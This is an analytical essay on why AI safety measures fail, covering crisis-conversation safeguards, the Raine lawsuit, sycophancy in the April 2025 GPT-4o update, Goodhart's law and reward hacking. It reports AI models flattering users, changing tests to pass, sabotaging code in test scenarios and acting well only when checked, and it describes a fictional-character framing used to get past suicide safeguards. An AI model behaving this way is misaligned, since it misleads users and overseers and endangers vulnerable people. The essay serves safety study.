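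Filters for toxic text can also remove harmless writing by particular groups. A word may be a slur in one community and a friendly form of address in another, but a word list removes both uses. Dodge and colleagues found in 2021 that a list used to clean a large collection of web text removed African American English at a much higher rate than white American English. A model trained on the remaining text will probably handle African American English less well. If speakers of that dialect are a small share of users, the developer may see no change in average performance.

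Filtering private information has a clearer benefit. Suppose training data collected from the web contains the home phone numbers of 1,000 people, and a filter removes 950. The model can't accidentally repeat those 950 to a stranger, and an attacker can't get one of them by asking repeatedly. But a filter that deletes everything that looks like a phone number will also delete the numbers of poison centres and crisis lines, which a user may urgently need.

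## How measures fail when nobody is attacking

Breast cancer screening, like a safety classifier, has to pick out a few harmful cases from many harmless ones, but tumours don't adapt to the screening software. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial of AI-supported screening in about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other group, AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

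Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Both groups had a specificity of 98.5%, so about 15 in every 1,000 women without cancer had a false alarm. In January 2026, ecancer reported that interim results had shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload.

The gap between 80.5% and 73.8% may overstate the benefit. If AI finds more slow-growing cancers that would never have caused symptoms, its percentage rises without helping the women. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, are a better test. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women compared with 93. That difference could be due to chance, but AI-supported screening did at least about as well as two radiologists, with much less work.

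A hospital with similar patients, equipment and staff can expect similar results next year. A spam filter's operator can't expect that, because spammers will have spent the year looking for ways past the filter. But error rates can change even without an opponent:

- **The population changes.** Among women with extremely dense breasts, screening with AI found only 71.1% of cancers. A clinic that sees many such women would probably find fewer than 80.5% of cancers with exactly the same software.
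- **Some cases are rare.** The trial's figures imply about 420 cancers in the AI group. A type of tumour that makes up one in 400 cancers would have appeared about once, so the AI could miss every tumour of that type without much effect on the average.
- **People trust the software too much.** In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists rated mammograms with the help of suggestions that they believed came from AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

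The 80.5% therefore measures Swedish radiologists and the software working together. A hospital that buys only the software can't assume it will get the same result.

### Conversations about suicide and psychosis

A chatbot's reply can affect the person it is meant to protect, whereas a mammogram doesn't affect the tumour. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages represent about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

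OpenAI also said that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of replies that fell short of its guidelines by about 65% in both kinds of conversation. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of replies that met the guidelines rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI was evaluating its own product against its own guidelines. Clinicians who rated the model's replies agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, so many clinicians may still reject a reply that meets the guidelines.

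Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) had reported that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. The chatbot might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but give a harmful answer many messages later. Attackers can use long conversations to weaken a model's refusals, but in this case the user isn't trying to get around the safeguards.

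Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, tested models on transcripts from 18 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. They gave each model a real conversation up to a particular message, and a second model judged the reply. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time. With 350 earlier messages added to the conversation, the figure rose to 41.1%. Some of that increase may be because the users who had such long conversations differed from the others. The percentages also don't apply to ordinary users, since the researchers chose harmful conversations.

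Filters have trouble catching this kind of decline because there may be no single message to block. *AI Psychosis* (2026), a study of delusion-related language, warns that individually harmless replies can together reinforce a user's beliefs. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), many simulated conversations became more worrying as they went on, partly because supportive replies fed the simulated user's vulnerability. A chatbot that learned flattery in training may be especially prone to this.

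OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a response to the problem in which a separate model writes short notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT can consult them in later conversations. OpenAI says its updates improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the warning signs were spread over several conversations. It doesn't give the starting rates, so the 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

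Outside tests in 2026 found that chatbots differed widely in how long they kept suggesting help to a user who refused it. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user mentioned suicidal thoughts, then turned down each suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. All the chatbots suggested help, and they did so in their first reply 99.7% of the time. But on average, Gemini 3.7 Flash kept suggesting it through 9.94 refusals and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. In all five cases where the researchers tested two versions of the same chatbot, the newer one gave up sooner.

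Every chatbot would have scored nearly perfectly on a test that stopped after the first reply. Adaptive attacks expose the same weakness in static tests, but this user wasn't adapting to anything. Many people in distress turn down help at first, so developers should expect users to do this.

More persistence isn't necessarily better, though. Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely asked whether the user was safe after a change of subject, while the Claude models asked in nearly every reply after a refusal but rarely suggested outside help. Chatbots urged the user to seek help in 8,818 replies but asked what was stopping them in only 2% of those. Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be.

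*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) counted harmful behaviours instead, such as agreeing that a situation is hopeless or discouraging contact with other people. The study simulated 960 conversations of 20 turns with users who were thinking about or planning suicide. The companion apps Character.AI and Replika, which people use for friendship or romance, averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation. General chatbots averaged 5.0, ranging from 12.0 for Grok 4.3 to 1.4 for Claude Sonnet 5. Even the two safest chatbots did something harmful in nearly half of their conversations.

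The two studies tested different Claude models, but their results also depend heavily on what the researchers counted. Counting hotline mentions doesn't show whether a chatbot helped or harmed someone, since it can stop mentioning hotlines without saying anything harmful, or repeat a number ten times without helping. Both studies used simulated users, so neither can show what happens to a real person afterwards.

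### Detecting one user in 667

Suppose a developer builds a detector for users at risk of suicide. If 0.15% of users are at risk, there are 1,500 of them in every million. The detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

| Per million users | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At risk | 1,350 | 150 |
| Not at risk | 9,985 | 988,515 |

Only about 12% of the flagged users are at risk. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases.

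How the developer should respond to the flags depends on how much harm a false alarm does. A gentle question about how someone is feeling does little harm to the other 9,985 people, but sending the police to their homes could be frightening and dangerous. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

Unlike attackers, most of the 150 missed users are probably not trying to avoid detection. If the developer improves the detector so that it catches 95%, it will miss 75 users, and those 75 won't teach others how to escape notice. Repeated attempts help an attacker get past a filter, but repeated messages from a user in distress can make detection more likely. If a detector misses each worrying message 10% of the time, and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses five in a row is one in 100,000.

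False alarms also accumulate. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and its errors are again independent, someone who sends 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. A developer therefore needs to look for a pattern in the messages rather than act on each flag separately.

### When a refusal does harm

Refusing is the right response when a detector correctly flags a request for help building a bomb, but refusing a user it correctly flags as in distress can still be a mistake, because that person still needs help after the conversation ends.

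*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 people who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis. Many did so because they couldn't reach a professional or were afraid of burdening other people. In interviews for *It happened to be the perfect thing*, most participants described chatbots as understanding and non-judgmental, and one said a chatbot felt safer than friends and therapists. If a chatbot suddenly replies that it can't continue, someone like this may feel rejected by the only support they were willing to try.

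*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that abrupt refusals can cause psychological harm and might increase the risk of physical harm. That is plausible, but the evidence is mostly users' descriptions of how refusals felt, which don't show how often a refusal makes someone more likely to hurt themselves. Giving dangerous information to someone who is suicidal has a much more obvious risk, so the possible harm of refusing is no reason to provide it.

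A chatbot that declines to give dangerous information can still say that it is worried, ask whether the person is safe, and help them contact someone they trust. Ajmani and colleagues suggest judging such a reply by whether it makes the person more ready to take a positive step and less likely to take a harmful one, which a count of refusals doesn't measure.

### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, and the two sides disagree about why the safeguards failed and who was responsible.

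According to the family's *First Amended Complaint*, Adam repeatedly told ChatGPT that he was suicidal and had attempted suicide. When he asked about a method, ChatGPT at first resisted and suggested crisis resources, but it answered after he said he was creating a character. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT had already taught him to get around its safeguards by telling him it could help if he was asking for a piece of writing. It also alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a suicide note.

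The family says that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. If so, the detector worked repeatedly but no effective response followed, so improving detection alone would have made little difference.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It attributes the harm at least partly to his "misuse" of the product and points out that its terms forbid asking for advice about suicide, as TechSpot reports. According to TechYes, OpenAI also argues in its court filing that users may not bypass its protective measures and that ChatGPT had directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says the complaint quotes selected parts of the chats and omits important context about his mental health and circumstances. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI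 was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Carrier Management (2025).

If the complaint's account of the exchange is right, Adam changed his request to get past a safety measure. That fits the definition of an adaptive opponent, but he was also the person the measure was supposed to protect. The complaint also says he told ChatGPT he wanted someone to discover his plan and stop him. Closing his account would have stopped him from rewording his requests, but might have left him more isolated.

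Adam was also much easier to recognize than most attackers. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can open a new account and hide their purpose from the start. Adam had described his intentions for months in the same account, so a model that considered this history would have had strong reason to doubt that he was asking about a character. A model needs much less robustness to resist a one-sentence excuse from a user like him than to resist a skilled jailbreaker.

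The complaint also criticizes a change in OpenAI's rules. It says that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, but that in May 2024 OpenAI told it to stay in such conversations without encouraging or enabling self-harm. The family calls these two instructions contradictory, but crisis counsellors routinely follow both by staying on the line and not discussing methods. The stronger criticism is that, by the family's account, ChatGPT stayed in the conversation and did encourage or enable self-harm.

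*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many similar lawsuits now form a single coordinated proceeding in California. Eight states also sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of making unfounded safety claims. Their examples include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice, where the user may simply have believed a false answer.

### Why models guess

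A language model learns to produce likely text, and likely text isn't always true. It can learn a rule of grammar from millions of examples, but the birthday of an obscure scientist may appear only once in its training data, or never. The model can still produce a date that looks right, even when nobody is trying to trick it.

The usual way of scoring models makes the problem worse, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and none by admitting ignorance. A developer who trains or selects models for high scores will therefore tend to favour models that guess.

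Suppose a wrong answer instead loses w points. A model that is right with probability p earns p − (1 − p)w on average by answering, so it should answer only if

p > w / (1 + w)

When a test gives one point for a right answer and none for declining to answer, the penalty for a wrong answer determines how sure a model should be before it answers. With a penalty of one point, it should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of three points, more than 75%. This works only if the model can tell how likely it is to be right, because a model that is 90% sure of a false answer will still give it.

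Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a test called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model can't answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. The company published these rates in autumn 2026, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*:

| Model | Hallucination rate |
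|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

These percentages are shares of the questions each model didn't answer correctly, so the total number of false answers also depends on how much the model knows. Suppose one model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, giving 236 false answers. Another answers only 500 correctly but guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest, giving 20. The first would score higher on a test that counts only correct answers, but the second is safer for someone who can't check its answers.

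The wide range suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce guessing. Users who ask ordinary questions won't look for new ways to make the model guess, so an improvement should last as long as they keep asking similar questions. The same improvement would not stop a propagandist, who can ask the model for false statements.

### People who stop watching

Developers often rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. This can fail for ordinary human reasons, as it did in the 2018 Uber crash. The emergency brake was off, so the safety driver had to intervene, but American investigators found that she had been looking at her phone and noticed the pedestrian too late. They also blamed Uber for failing to guard against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

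Rare problems are hard to spot even for people looking for them. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching images for target objects missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. People who have seen hundreds of images without a target decide more quickly that the next one has none.

Making an AI system more reliable can therefore make its human reviewer less reliable. Suppose a system makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions and a reviewer catches 80 of them, leaving 20. The developer then improves the system so it makes only 20 mistakes in the same number of decisions. If the reviewer, who now rarely sees a mistake, catches only four, 16 still get through. The improvement has cut the system's mistakes by 80%, but uncaught mistakes by only 20%.

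Operators can counter this by planting known errors among the real cases. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays their screeners check. The planted cases keep reviewers alert and show how many errors they miss. Reviewers can also record their own judgement before seeing the AI's suggestion, which makes it harder to agree by reflex. Both measures take time, so they reduce the savings that led the operator to use AI.

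### Audits, staged release, warnings and defaults

Some of the best measures against mistakes would be weak against an opponent because they depend on harmful cases being reasonably common, easy to recognize or unintended.

Random audits estimate how often a system fails. If experts review 1,000 randomly chosen answers and find ten harmful ones, the true rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. The experts can also check whether the harmful answers share a cause, such as an outdated medical guideline. But an audit of this size, like Meta's prevalence samples, would probably miss an opponent's rare, disguised cases. Audits can still deter people with something to lose, such as a medical licence, but not someone using a throwaway account.

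Rare cases can be hard to find even when nobody hides them. In the suicide example, the 150 missed users are among almost 989,000 unflagged ones, so reviewers would have to read the conversations of about 6,600 people to find one. Reviewers would do better to read more of the conversations in which the detector was unsure, along with a smaller random sample of the rest.

**Staged release** begins with few users and close supervision. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, from Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample from then on. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments,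 which limits the damage a mistake can do.

If the first 100 patients have no serious problems, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 such patients, the limit falls to about 0.6%. Checking these patients would reveal a common mistake early, but probably not an allergic reaction that affects one patient in 10,000. An opponent could report symptoms honestly while physicians checked every case, then lie once physicians checked only a sample. People have little reason to do that for acne cream, but they would have a strong reason if the AI prescribed opioids.

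Warnings help people who would want to avoid the harm if they noticed it. A chatbot can say it is unsure of a drug dose, or suggest a break, as ChatGPT does during very long sessions. A warning doesn't stop a fraudster, who already knows the message is false. Warnings can also stop working on honest users. If a chatbot attaches the same warning to every medical answer, people will learn to skip it, even when it matters.

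Better defaults protect people who never change their settings. In October 2025, OpenAI said it was moving sensitive conversations that started with other models to safer ones. This is especially useful in a crisis because the user doesn't have to recognize the danger or make a decision. Other protections require the user to act beforehand. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted person for ChatGPT to notify if the user may need support. An isolated person may never set it up, or may have nobody to name.

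An opponent can turn off a default safeguard or switch to a product without it. Users in distress can also switch without trying to defeat the safeguard, since some may prefer a companion app that always agrees with them.

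## Pressure that comes from training or from the model itself

Training favours whatever scores well, so tests that give no credit for "I don't know" tend to produce models that guess, even though no developer wants that and no user is attacking anything. Training can weaken a safety measure in the same way, and a capable enough model might also start looking for the measure's flaws itself.

### Goodhart's law

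In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it to control events. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe four ways this can happen:

- **Regressional.** Choosing the highest scores also means choosing the luckiest errors. A basketball team that picks players by height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), will get players who are less good than their height seemed to promise.
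- **Extremal.** Extreme scores fall outside the range in which the measure worked. A wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit, so it is least reliable in the worst storms.
- **Causal.** Acting on the measure breaks its link with the goal. A teacher who adds ten marks to some pupils' scores hasn't taught them anything.
- **Adversarial.** Someone with other aims exploits the measure. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them.

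*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial type is too broad and depends on who is acting, while the other types depend on statistics. For example, when a teacher adds marks to pupils' tests, the failure is causal if the teacher uses the test to track their progress, but adversarial if the school uses it to judge the teacher. The marks are equally useless in both cases, but the distinction still matters to the school because a teacher whose pay depends on marks will look for another way to raise them after the school locks up the answer sheets.

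Searching harder for high scores can do anything from a little good to a lot of harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. If such errors are frequent enough, raising the score can make the true result worse.

Suppose a model writes several answers to each question, and an automatic grader picks the one it scores highest. Each answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being nonsense that the grader scores above any good answer. The grader will pick nonsense about 1% of the time if it chooses from 10 answers, and about 63% of the time if it chooses from 1,000. The model is the same in both cases and isn't trying to fool the grader. The failure rate rises because the developer has the grader choose from more answers.

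Training makes a model more likely to give high-scoring answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a grader that favours long answers because informative answers tend to be longer. Training a model against this grader produces longer answers that are no better. The models in the study were too weak to manipulate a grader on purpose, but the paper warns that its results might not hold for later models that could.

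A model that deliberately looks for flaws in its grader is an adaptive opponent, whereas training that finds them by chance is not. If the developer corrects the grader's preference for long answers, nothing else goes wrong until training comes across a new flaw. But a model that knows about the grader and is trying to get a high score can start looking for another flaw at once, and can behave well whenever it expects to be checked. The bad answers may look identical in both cases, so a single failure rarely shows whether the model exploited the flaw deliberately.

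### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because the update had made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

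OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account OpenAI published a few days earlier, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

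Changing how much each signal counts towards the reward can make training favour a behaviour it used to discourage, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose a flattering reply loses 2 points on the main signal and gains 3 on user ratings. If the main signal makes up 80% of the reward and ratings make up 20%, flattery loses 1 point overall. If each makes up half, flattery gains half a point, and training starts to favour it.

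OpenAI's tests before release gave little warning of the model's sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, covered maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results mostly looked good. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release concentrated on direct harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also tested high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style.

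OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. It decided that their approval outweighed the testers' doubts, and later said this was wrong. The trial was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on users' approval. The trial measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get better ratings, which a model can do by flattering people.

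The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised several changes:

- It would add tests for sycophancy, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even if user ratings were good.
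- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a new version first.
- It would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using their feedback.

A user who gives a kind reply a thumbs-up is only saying they liked it, but training on many such ratings can push a model towards flattery. Nobody in this episode was trying to get past a safeguard, so tests designed around malicious users were unlikely to catch the flattery.

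### How much models flatter, and why

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) measured how often 14 models supported a user's claim when they should have corrected or questioned it. The rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. Adding a short profile of the user just before the message raised the rate for every model, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini. The users were invented, so these figures don't estimate rates in real conversations, but OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

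The models also wrongly agreed more often with users who seemed closed to disagreement (34.2%) than with the most open users (14.0%), so they may be least likely to correct the people who most need it.

None of those 14 models is among the newest. In November 2026, Gray Swan reported a sycophancy rate of 17.0% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, but it used a different test, so the figures aren't comparable.

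Researchers disagree about whether sycophancy is increasing. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared 54 models' replies to 60 standard opening messages and found no clear trend over time. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (Губайловский) reports that a Stanford study found an increase. Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison used only first replies, so it would miss an increase that appears later in conversations.

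Competition could reward flattery if users prefer it. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people make decisions, some with advice from a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial view than against it. But people found the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when it was instructed to be more sycophantic, so competition may not push flattery much above its present level. The ordinary chatbot also moved people away from their initial leanings on average, though 82% of the experts surveyed beforehand had expected the opposite. This was probably because it gave people useful information along with the flattery.

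Many researchers blame sycophancy on *preference training*, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answer that people or other models prefer. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this explanation on three small models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. Averaging their results over the three models gives these rates:

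| Test | After learning to predict text | After training on example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Flatters the user when giving personal advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training began. Preference training increased it in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. This suggests that removing user ratings from training wouldn't remove sycophancy. It doesn't contradict OpenAI's account, which concerns a new reward signal in one update to a different model.

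Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found only a weak preference for agreement in human ratings. In one large dataset, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. One exception was on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, where the gap was 23.4 points when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters.

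Developers can also encourage sycophancy by accident when they write instructions for automatic graders. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

For each of 20 values, the researchers then trained copies of a small model with instructions that favoured the value, and other copies with instructions that favoured its opposite. After 10 training steps, the copies trained to favour the values agreed wrongly 0.3 percentage points more often than the other copies. The gap grew to 1.1 points after 250 steps and 3.0 points after 1,000. The researchers had picked values likely to encourage sycophancy, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.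 The experiment is still a clear example of optimization pressure, because the instructions stayed the same while further training made more use of their flaw.

### Reward hacking

In *reward hacking*, a model earns a high score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. For example, a coding agent that has to make a program pass its tests might change the tests or store the expected answers in the program. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that developers have to design training tasks carefully to keep models from settling on such solutions.

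Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. In November 2026, the average rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Users who assign such tasks don't want the agent to cheat, because they would get a program that passes its tests but doesn't work.

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used coding agents to search existing tests for flaws that a model could exploit. They argue that test designers should build tests to be secure from the start. This makes sense even if models rarely look for flaws on purpose, because training and selection can still favor behavior that exploits them.

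In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks with possible shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the code that measures success. In 72% of the cases where a model took a shortcut, it explicitly justified the shortcut in its written reasoning, which suggests that models often treat a shortcut as a legitimate solution. These models were doing more than repeating a habit from training, but they weren't necessarily trying to deceive anyone.

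### Whether safety measures have to withstand the model

In Google DeepMind's account of misalignment, the AI is the adversary. Researchers disagree about whether developers should design every safety measure on that assumption.

FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that training can make a model act as an adversary to the model that grades it. Many plans for making AI safe use one model to train or check another. If a grader's marks determine what the main model learns, training rewards the main model for exploiting the grader's mistakes. Every machine-learning system that does anything difficult seems to have exploitable mistakes, so a more capable main model will probably find more of them. The main model doesn't have to be malicious, because the adversary could be "a relatively stupid optimization process".

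The main evidence for this view comes from the board game Go. KataGo plays better than any human, but FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent that beat it in 97% of games, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Being very good at a task evidently doesn't make a system hard to exploit.

Others reply that a grader only has to be right about the answers the model currently writes, not every possible answer. As those answers change, people can rate some of the new ones, and the developer can update the grader. Developers also commonly penalize a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, so training stays fairly close to answers that people have checked. On this view, a weak grader makes training more expensive because people have to rate more answers, but it doesn't make the model dangerous.

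They also question why a model would look for flaws at all. A model that has learned to want good results has no reason to fool the grader, but one that has learned to want high marks does, just as a patient who is paid for a low temperature reading has a reason to cool the thermometer. Developers can't yet reliably tell which of these a model has learned to want, and the two kinds of model may behave identically until a chance to cheat appears.

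Much of the disagreement is about how quickly people can correct flaws in the grader compared with how quickly training finds them. Suppose people take 50 training steps to notice and correct each flaw. If training finds a new flaw every 1,000 steps, the grader rewards bad behaviour 5% of the time. If a more capable model finds one every 100 steps, the grader rewards bad behaviour half the time. FAR.AI accepts that regular human feedback helps, but warns that a model may find flaws faster than people can correct them.

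The Go result shows that a very capable system can have exploitable flaws. It is weaker evidence that ordinary training will find them, because the researchers trained their program specifically to beat KataGo. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, 1,000 steps of training with flawed instructions produced a gap of only 3 points. A developer would have had time to notice a change that slow, but only by measuring sycophancy separately, which OpenAI had not done in 2025.

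The GPT-4o episode counts against the argument that regular updates are enough. Updating a grader helps only if people give the right feedback, and the feedback OpenAI added was part of the problem. More thumbs-up ratings would not have corrected a model that had learned to earn them with flattery. OpenAI noticed and reversed the problem within days, but it had to disregard a metric that still looked good.

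Evidence from reward hacking partly supports both views. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that simple changes to close off shortcuts cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of about 88%, without making the models worse at the tasks. If the models had been searching persistently for ways to cheat, many would presumably have found others. But models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, perhaps because honest solutions were harder to find. A check that works on the behaviour developers see today can therefore fail when users bring harder problems, even if the model hasn't changed.

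Most of this evidence is more consistent with models taking a convenient shortcut than with models searching for any way past a check, but developers can't assume this will remain true. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes test scenarios in which leading models sabotaged code or assisted fraud. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that help people catch misbehaving AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

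Developers can reduce the pressure on a check by keeping it out of training. FAR.AI rates the risk of exploitation as high when a grader provides the training signal, but low to medium for a tool that only tests the model, because training doesn't reward the model for fooling that tool. Some pressure remains if the developer uses the results to choose between models. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions on 100 tasks each, and every version misbehaves 5% of the time. There is a 53% chance that at least one version will misbehave at most once in its test. A developer who releases that version will believe it misbehaves at most 1% of the time.

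The developer can correct for this luck by testing the chosen version again on new tasks, where it will misbehave about five times in 100. Retesting won't help if the model can recognize tests and behaves well only during them.

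## Which AI harms face an adaptive opponent

Users, training or the model itself can put pressure on a safety measure, but some harms involve very little pressure of any kind. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) gives the best available count of the ways AI causes harm. Hoffmann, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), took a random sample of 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of more than 1,200 reports of harm and near misses.

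Hoffmann sorts the causes into six kinds. Three are intentional: building a system to do harm, misusing an ordinary system, and attacking an AI system. The other three are unintentional: failures of the AI (including bias), failures of the people supervising it, and *integration harm*, where a system works as intended but does damage because of where someone uses it.

### What the incident counts show

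AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200 incidents, more than any other cause. In another 48, someone intended harm, but Hoffmann couldn't tell whether they had misused an ordinary system or used one built to cause harm. Those 48 don't include confirmed cases of misuse or harm by design. Because one incident can have several causes, the 111 incidents without an AI failure can't all be attributed to people. Hoffmann concludes that most incidents had unintentional causes.

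The database relies on journalists, who prefer striking stories, so Hoffmann suspects that it contains too much misuse and too little integration harm. But Hoffmann also treated unclear cases as unintentional, which lowers the count of misuse. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, which rates incidents from the same database, warns that the incidents don't include harms that build up over many events, such as lost jobs.

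The count is quite different for generative AI alone. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined 499 incidents and found malicious use in 198, or 40%. Hallucination, where a model states a falsehood as fact, contributed to 56. Li and colleagues found a similar contrast with an earlier study of AI in general, which they attributed to differences between generative AI and older kinds. Deepfakes are usually made at someone's request, whereas a faulty facial recognition system can get an innocent man arrested without anyone intending it.

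The AI Incident Database also sorts incidents by main cause, with 699 attributed to AI, 281 to humans and eight to something else. The "human" category includes poor choices of training data as well as malice, so it doesn't show how many incidents were malicious.

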